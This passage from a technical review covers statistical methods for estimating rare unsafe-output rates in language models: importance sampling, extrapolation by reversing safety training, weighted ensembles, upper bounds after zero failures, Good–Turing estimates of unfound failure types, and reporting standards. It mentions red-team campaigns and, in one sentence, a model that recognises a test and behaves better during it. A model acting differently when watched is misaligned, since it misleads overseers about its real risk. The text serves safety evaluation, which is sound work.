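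Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get around the safety training. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 rose from about 1 in a million to 19% with the wording most likely to produce one.

To turn such probabilities into an unsafe rate, testers also need to average them over a good sample of requests. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the model answers those harmfully once in 10,000 tries, these requests add only 1 in 10 million to the overall rate. Angell and colleagues used estimates for 30% of the reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with good results. Such forecasts can fail if the test requests lack a type that occurs in real use. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026)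 finds that a related forecasting method usually overestimates failure rates but can underestimate them when the test set misses a rare type of input with a high failure rate.

### When the altered model fails in different ways

Importance sampling is unbiased as long as the altered version can produce every harmful answer that the target model can. In practice, the altered version may produce some of these answers so rarely that they never appear in the sample.

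Suppose the target model has two harmful answers, with probabilities of 1 in 100,000 and 9 in 100,000. The altered version gives the first 20% of the time and the second once in a million samples. In about 99.95% of tests with 500 samples, only the first appears, and the estimate is about a tenth of the true rate. In the remaining tests, the second answer appears once with a weight of 90, and the estimate jumps to 18%. The average over all tests equals the true rate, even though almost every test underestimates it about tenfold.

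Reichherzer and colleagues found errors of this kind in real models. They estimated how often a model trained to write more secure code still wrote insecure code. For one task, direct sampling gave a rate of 1.2 in 10,000, but two importance-sampling estimates were 60 to 80 times too low. None of the insecure programs in the direct sample appeared among the failures of the altered version.

The paper's own method, ALE, reverses the change that safety training made to the model's token probabilities, then continues in that direction until failures are common. It measures the failure rate there and how fast the rate is changing, and extrapolates back to the safety-trained model. For the same task, ALE's estimate was only 31% too high. Across all comparisons, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, and each used a batch of 1,024 labelled outputs.

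Importance sampling gave a closer estimate than ALE in every case where the altered version produced at least 90% of the target model's failures. In one of those cases, ALE's estimate was five times too high. Testers can't tell whether the altered version meets this threshold, because they would need the target model's rare failures to check.

A few months earlier, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) used a simpler form of extrapolation in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*. They mixed the token probabilities of a small model, Qwen 3 4B, with those of a less safe version in different proportions. They then measured how often each mixture gave harmful answers and fitted a straight line to the logarithm of that rate. If the rate is 10% when the original model's share is 0.6 and 1% when the share is 0.8, the line predicts 0.1% for the original model alone.

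Pernice and Aranguri tested whether the method could identify which requests would get at least one harmful answer in 100,000 tries, among those that had got none in 100. It did this as well as direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers, and better than importance sampling. However, they used the less safe version for importance sampling without the tuning that Angell and colleagues had done. The test also measured how well the method sorted requests by risk, not how accurately it estimated their rates. The line can mislead for the same reason as importance sampling. If the less safe version fails in only one of two ways, the line predicts only that kind of failure.

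### Other methods from 2026

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample from the original model rather than an altered one. They generate many answers at once and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to become harmful. They then copy answers in the small groups and drop some in the large ones, adjusting the answers' weights to keep each group's total weight the same.

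Suppose that 98 of 100 unfinished answers begin with a refusal and two do not. The method generates 50 continuations from each group, weighting each one by 0.98/50 in the refusal group and 0.02/50 = 0.0004 in the other. If five continuations from the other group are harmful and none from the refusal group are, the estimated probability of harm is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.2%. The estimate is unbiased however the answers are grouped, though poor grouping makes it less precise.

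With 1,024 samples per run, the best version of this method was off by 14% to 26% on three categories of harmful request, while the method of Angell and colleagues was off by 31% to 129%. But harmful answers were not very rare in this test, with rates between 0.25% and 3.8%. At a rate of 2.6%, 1,024 direct samples would contain about 27 harmful answers. The experiment used five runs, and an average over five runs of direct sampling would typically be off by about 9% at that rate, so direct sampling might have done as well.

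A clearer advantage is that the samples remain usable if the criteria change. Liu and colleagues estimated how often a small model wrote toxic stories, then lowered the threshold for toxicity and reused the samples. At the lowest threshold, their method's best estimates were off by 1% to 2%, while the estimate from Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low because that method had altered the model to target only the original definition. Safety criteria often change as testers learn more, and relabeling old outputs takes less work than running a new experiment.

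Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, studied the rarest events, with probabilities as low as one in a billion. They retrained a copy of the model to produce the event more often while limiting how much it differed from the original. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, with retraining included.

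In that comparison, the researchers estimated how often a particular token appeared in the output, because they could calculate the true rates accurately. The models were also small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. On the smaller model, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for these rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. That may be accurate enough to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to compare two similar models. Yang and colleagues also warn that the weights in a sample can look stable even when the altered model has missed a whole group of failures.

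The best estimator depends partly on how testers measure error. If the true rate is one in a million, an estimate of zero and an estimate of two in a million have the same squared error, although only the first suggests that the failure never happens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose an error measure that can handle estimates of zero and penalise underestimates more than overestimates. In their tests on very small models, a method that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily, and a less biased method generally did better when the two penalties were about equal. Penalising underestimates more heavily seems more appropriate before a release decision.

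### Automated judges and access to the model

| Method | Where the samples come from | Rarest rates tested | Access required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | An altered model | About 1 in 10,000 | Model weights |
| Pernice and Aranguri | Mixtures with a less safe version | About 1 in 100,000 | Token probabilities of both versions |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | A model with its safety training reversed | A few in 100,000 | Token probabilities before and after the training |
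| Liu and colleagues | The original model, with some unfinished answers copied | About 1 in 100,000 | Control over generation, plus internal data for the best version |
| Yang and colleagues | A retrained copy | 1 in a billion | Model weights |

In all five studies, a program classified the outputs that counted as failures. A program can detect insecure code or a particular token almost perfectly. For harmful answers, the program was usually a language model, so the result is the probability that this judge labels an answer harmful. If harmful answers are rare, the false alarms described earlier can account for most of the estimated rate, however good the sampling is.

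Importance sampling makes human judging more practical, since people can read 500 answers to a request but not 10,000. Judging 500 answers for each of the 313 requests would still take about 156,500 labels per model, nearly twice as many as TREC-8 had. Testers could instead have people judge a random sample of the altered model's answers, then divide each judged answer's importance weight by its probability of being sampled. The sample should include answers that the automated judge labeled safe.

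Developers have the access these methods require for their own models, and anyone has it for open-weight models. An outside tester who can only send requests to a commercial model and read the answers cannot use these methods and has to sample the model directly, with or without a detector to help choose which answers people read.

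## Interpreting a result with few or no unsafe outputs

An outside tester who can read only a few hundred of a model's answers may well find nothing unsafe. This result gives a likely upper bound on the model's unsafe rate if the trials were independent, but it is much less useful for choosing between two models.

### The upper limit after zero unsafe outputs

Suppose a target model's true unsafe rate is *p* and testers judge *n* outputs drawn independently. The chance that all of them are safe is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

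(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Doctors have used this "rule of three" since the 1980s. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting series of more than 30 patients without complications. For fewer trials, the exact limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which gives 13.9% for 20 trials, compared with 15% from the rule of three.

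After 500 outputs, all safe, the 95% upper limit on the unsafe rate is 0.6%. After 100,000, it is 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. A model with an unsafe rate of 0.6% would produce 500 safe outputs in a row only about one time in twenty. The probability that the rate is below 0.6% also depends on what testers had reason to believe beforehand, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

The limit rises gradually with the number of unsafe outputs found, from about 3/*n* with none to 4.7/*n* with one, 6.3/*n* with two and 7.8/*n* with three. In 500 trials, one unsafe output raises it from 0.6% to 0.9%. Missed failures also raise the limit. If reviewers overlook a fifth of unsafe outputs, the limit when they find none is 3/(0.8*n*), or 0.75% for 500 trials.

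Testers also need to allow for the number of harm categories. With ten categories and 500 clean trials in each, every category has an upper limit of 0.6%, but the chance that at least one true rate exceeds its limit could be as high as 40%. To be 95% confident that all ten true rates are within their limits, testers should set each limit at about 5.3/*n*, which is 1.1% here.

### Two models whose rates differ by half

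In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a paper from the security firm APIsec's research lab, Kaur (2026) asks how much a clean result, meaning no unsafe outputs, should change a tester's mind. Suppose a model's unsafe rate is either 0.1% or 0.05%, and testers try 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench benchmark. The chance of a clean result is 59% at the higher rate and 77% at the lower one, so the likelihood ratio of the higher rate to the lower is 0.77. If testers thought the two rates equally likely before the test, they should put the chance of the higher rate at 44% after a clean result.

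One unsafe output has a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which would raise that chance from 50% to 61%. Kaur measures the strength of evidence in bits, where one bit doubles or halves the odds. The clean result provides 0.375 bits of evidence and the single unsafe output provides 0.625.

The table gives the same calculation for other pairs of rates. A likelihood ratio below 1 favours the lower rate.

| Candidate rates | Clean result | One unsafe output |
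|---|---|---|
| 1% or 0.5% | 0.07 (3.779 bits) | 0.15 (2.772 bits) |
| 0.5% or 0.25% | 0.27 (1.882 bits) | 0.54 (0.879 bits) |
| 0.1% or 0.05% | 0.77 (0.375 bits) | 1.54 (0.625 bits) |
| 0.01% or 0.005% | 0.97 (0.038 bits) | 1.95 (0.963 bits) |

At 1%, a clean result is stronger evidence than a single unsafe output, and Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks as worthless. But both results favour the lower rate, because testers would expect about five unsafe outputs in 520 if the rate were 1%. A clean result would also be unusual, occurring only about 7% of the time even if the true rate were 0.5%.

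Testers need far more prompts when failures are rare. If the candidate failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, 458 prompts with no unsafe outputs reduce the odds of the higher rate tenfold. The same reduction takes 4,602 prompts if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, and 46,049 if they are 0.01% and 0.005%. A regulator who starts from even odds and considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would need a hundredfold reduction, which takes about twice as many prompts.

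Kaur assumes that at most 100,000 trials are feasible. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials with no unsafe outputs would not halve the odds, so Kaur concludes that developers should rely on other kinds of evidence. The limit is an assumption about cost. Angell and colleagues had an automated judge score over three million answers per model, though 100,000 is generous for human judges.

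Comparing two models is harder still. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an unsafe-output rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, testers need about 3,679 prompts per model. With 520 per model, the chance is about 23%. Distinguishing 0.05% from 0.1% with the same 80% chance takes about 37,000 prompts per model.

As a quick check for small counts, suppose testers judge 500 outputs from each of two models and find none unsafe from A and three from B. If both models had the same low rate, each unsafe output would be equally likely to come from either one, so all three would come from B in 1/2³ = 12.5% of cases. With five unsafe outputs, all would come from B in only 3% of cases. B's true rate would have to be about 1.3% for testers to have an 80% chance of finding at least five unsafe outputs among its 500.

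Comparing upper limits does not reliably show which system is safer. If A has no unsafe outputs in 500 trials and B has none in 1,000, their upper limits are 0.6% and 0.3%, but B's is lower only because testers tried it more often. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that comparisons based on the rule of three can be incoherent.

A single unsafe output that testers can reproduce shows that the model is capable of that failure, a possibility that no number of safe outputs can rule out. As Yang and colleagues point out, the unsafe output doesn't show how often the failure happens.

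### When trials are not independent

All these figures assume that the trials are independent. Suppose testers send 50 requests ten times each and get 500 safe answers. If the model always fails on some requests and never on others, they have effectively run only 50 trials, and the upper limit is 5.8% instead of 0.6%.

Prompts written from the same template cause a milder version of this problem. Survey statisticians divide the number of trials by a design effect,

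1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between results within a template. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 500 prompts provide about as much information as 147 independent ones. This is only an approximation, and Kaur recommends computing the interval with a model that includes the correlation.

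Kaur gives the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 as an example of the resulting confusion. According to the card, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. The testers drew five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that can cause a failure, but not the share of responses that are harmful.

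Adaptive red teaming violates the independence assumption more seriously. A red-teamer who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. To run a second, testers must start again with a different person or random seed and carry nothing over from the first campaign. The limit can also be invalid if testers use the results so far to decide when to stop. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same limit for false alarms, notes that testers need a different procedure in that case.

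A campaign can still provide more evidence than thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a red-team method succeeds in 90% of campaigns against unsafe models and 10% against acceptable ones. One failed campaign then reduces the odds that the model is unsafe ninefold, as much as about 4,400 clean prompts would with candidate rates of 0.1% and 0.05%. If the method instead succeeds in 85% of campaigns against acceptable models, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than that single failure. These numbers are Kaur's illustrations. Estimating real ones would require testing the method on a reference model known to have the failure and on models known to be acceptable. Even then, a failed campaign could look more reassuring than it is if the target model recognises the test and behaves better during it.

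The limit also applies only to the kind of requests that testers sampled. Kaur compared two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user requests. Similarity averaged about 0.18 within the benchmarks but about 0.06 between benchmark and user requests, on a scale where 1 means identical wording. The comparison did not include real attacks, so the benchmarks might still resemble those.

### Failure types that nobody has found

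Developers may also want to know whether testing has missed whole kinds of failure. Suppose testers have a random sample of 50 unsafe outputs and sort them by the technique that produced them.

| Failure type | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| Role play | 22 |
| Translation | 12 |
| Request split over several messages | 7 |
| Two other types | 2 each |
| Five other types | 1 each |

The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next unsafe output will be of a new type is the share of the sample that belongs to types seen exactly once. Here that share is 5/50, so the chance is about 10%.

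Of the 50 outputs, 45 share a type with at least one of the other 49. The remaining five do not, so each would have been a new type if drawn last. This suggests that about a tenth of outputs drawn after the first 49 should be of types that do not appear among those 49.

The estimate depends on the total number of outputs sampled. If those 50 were all the unsafe outputs in a random sample of 100,000, the chance that the next output sampled will be unsafe in a new way is about 5 in 100,000.

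*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) brought these methods from ecology to software testing. One of them gives a minimum for the number of undiscovered types: the square of the number of types seen once, divided by twice the number seen twice. Here that is 5²/(2 × 2), or about six undiscovered types.

With 50 outputs, such estimates are rough. Böhme cites a proof that the mean squared error of Good–Turing is less than 1/*n*, so the typical error here could be as large as 14 percentage points, which is more than the estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a stricter guarantee, that with 95% confidence the error is at most 1/*n* + 2.42 × √((ln 80)/*n*). This limit is 74 percentage points for 50 outputs and still 1.6 points for 100,000. Both figures are worst cases, and actual errors are often smaller.

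The estimate also depends on how testers define a type. If they put the five rare types into one called "other", no type has been seen exactly once and the estimate falls to zero. If they count every rewording as its own type, it rises to 100%. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) reports the same effect in data from wearable motion sensors, where dividing 14 activities into 44 and then 78 narrower situations raised the estimated share of situations with too little data.

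### Why targeted search misleads the estimate

Good–Turing assumes that every draw comes from the same distribution, but red-teamers choose their next attack based on what they have already found. Suppose a team finds five types of attack and records ten successful variants of each. It has 50 findings and no type seen only once, so the estimated chance that the next success will be a new type is zero, although the team may have tried only five ideas. If the team instead moved on to a new type after every success, it would see each type only once and the estimate would be 100%.

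Software testers have studied this problem in fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of generated inputs to try to make it fail. Some fuzzers build new inputs from earlier ones that reached new parts of the code. Böhme's 2018 experiments suggested that estimates of the remaining risk worked reasonably well even for such a fuzzer. But *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that estimators designed for undirected fuzzing substantially underestimate the risk when earlier discoveries guide the search. An engineer who trusted these estimators might stop a test that should run orders of magnitude longer.

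Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, tested a later estimator meant to correct for guided search and found that its estimates were at least 100 times too low on all eight programs. Their own estimator was typically about 30 times too high, which is the safer kind of error.

They also examined the case in which one trial reveals several new things. Counting each thing separately makes the estimate too high, so they count the trials that revealed something no other trial did. Red-team testers could do the same with whole campaigns. If three of 20 independent campaigns each found at least one failure type that no other campaign did, the chance that another campaign will find a new type is about 15%. The messages within a campaign don't need to be independent of one another, because the method counts campaigns.

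### The chance that a user meets an undiscovered defect

*Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) applies the same fraction to people testing software before release. It treats each report as a draw from the population of users, and uses the number of defects reported exactly once, divided by the number of reports, as an upper bound on the chance that the next user will meet an unreported defect. Unlike a count of remaining defects, this bound gives more weight to defects that many users would meet.

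The bound holds only on average. In a simulation with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3%, slightly above the true chance's average of 27.7%, but it was at or above the true chance in only 53% of samples. A developer who needs a reliable ceiling should therefore add a margin for sampling error.

It also requires data on what users encountered. Public bug lists don't provide this, because people usually report a bug only once, however many users it affects. Reports of unsafe outputs probably have the same flaw, so a random sample of real conversations would be a better source. If the sample contains no unsafe outputs, no failure type has been seen once, so the estimate is zero and testers have to use 3/*n* again.

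### Counting answers until the first unsafe one

Testers can also ask how many answers a model will give to one prompt before an unsafe one appears. If each answer has an independent 0.1% chance of being unsafe, the first unsafe one will be the 1,000th on average. But about 10% of the time it will come before the 106th answer, so 106 is a 90% lower bound on its position.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict such a bound from the text of the prompt:

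1. They generate many answers to one set of prompts and train a model to predict the wait.
2. They take a second set of prompts and fix in advance how many answers each may receive. Some of these prompts reach their limit without an unsafe answer.
3. They estimate how often an unsafe answer arrives before the predicted bound, using inverse-probability weights to correct for the limits, and adjust the predictions until this happens for no more than about 10% of prompts.

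The method allows the answers to a prompt to depend on one another, so it can cover an attacker who adapts to each reply. But the prompts must be drawn independently from the same distribution as future prompts.

The bounds held for close to 90% of 99,442 prompts, each a half-sentence that a small Llama model had to complete. A toxicity classifier labelled all of the experiment's answers, about 30 million, so human judges alone couldn't apply the method. The 90% is an average over all prompts, so testers can't assume that it applies to just the prompts with the highest bounds.

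### What a report should disclose

Kaur reviewed nine public documents published between 2023 and 2025 on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Only one result gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials, and no document described how far the trials depended on one another. The review was preliminary, and later documents may be better.

Testers already have most of the information readers need. The table continues the earlier example, in which six teams' detectors ranked 10,000 transcripts, on the assumption that reviewers found 12 unsafe transcripts in the pool.

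| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Trials | 10,000 transcripts, each from a different user |
| Judged and unjudged items | People judged 480; only detectors rated the other 9,520 |
| How testers selected items | All 180 in any detector's top 50, plus a random 300 of the other 9,820 |
| Unsafe outputs | 12 in the pool, none in the random sample |
| Interval | 12 to about 110 unsafe transcripts, or 0.12% to 1.1% |
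| Smallest detectable difference | Outside the pool, a rate near zero against one of about 2.2% |
| Topics with no finding | Three of ten harm categories, each with its own judged count and upper limit |

The interval's upper bound comes from the random sample. With no unsafe transcripts among the 300 sampled, up to about 1% of the other 9,820 could be unsafe. Topics with no known unsafe transcripts need their own row because bpref is undefined for them.

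The minimum detectable effect is the smallest difference that a test has a good chance, usually 80%, of detecting. Testers should calculate it before the test, while they can still add trials. Adding prompts or collecting more answers per prompt can lower it. In an example that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) takes from earlier work, collecting more answers per prompt reduced the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%.

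Some safety studies already report the smallest difference they could detect. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which measures how often AI agents leak private information while using a computer, could detect differences of 11.7 percentage points with 117 trials per group. It had as few as 18 trials for some kinds of failure, so it describes those results without testing them for significance.

*Mind the GAP* (2026) tests whether agents that refuse harmful requests in words also avoid harmful actions. It reports exact confidence intervals and a smallest detectable difference of 10 to 13 points, with about 252 trials per model in each condition. The paper also notes that its significance test did not account for correlation between the three runs of each scenario. When the analysis used only one run per scenario, 13 of the 16 significant differences remained.
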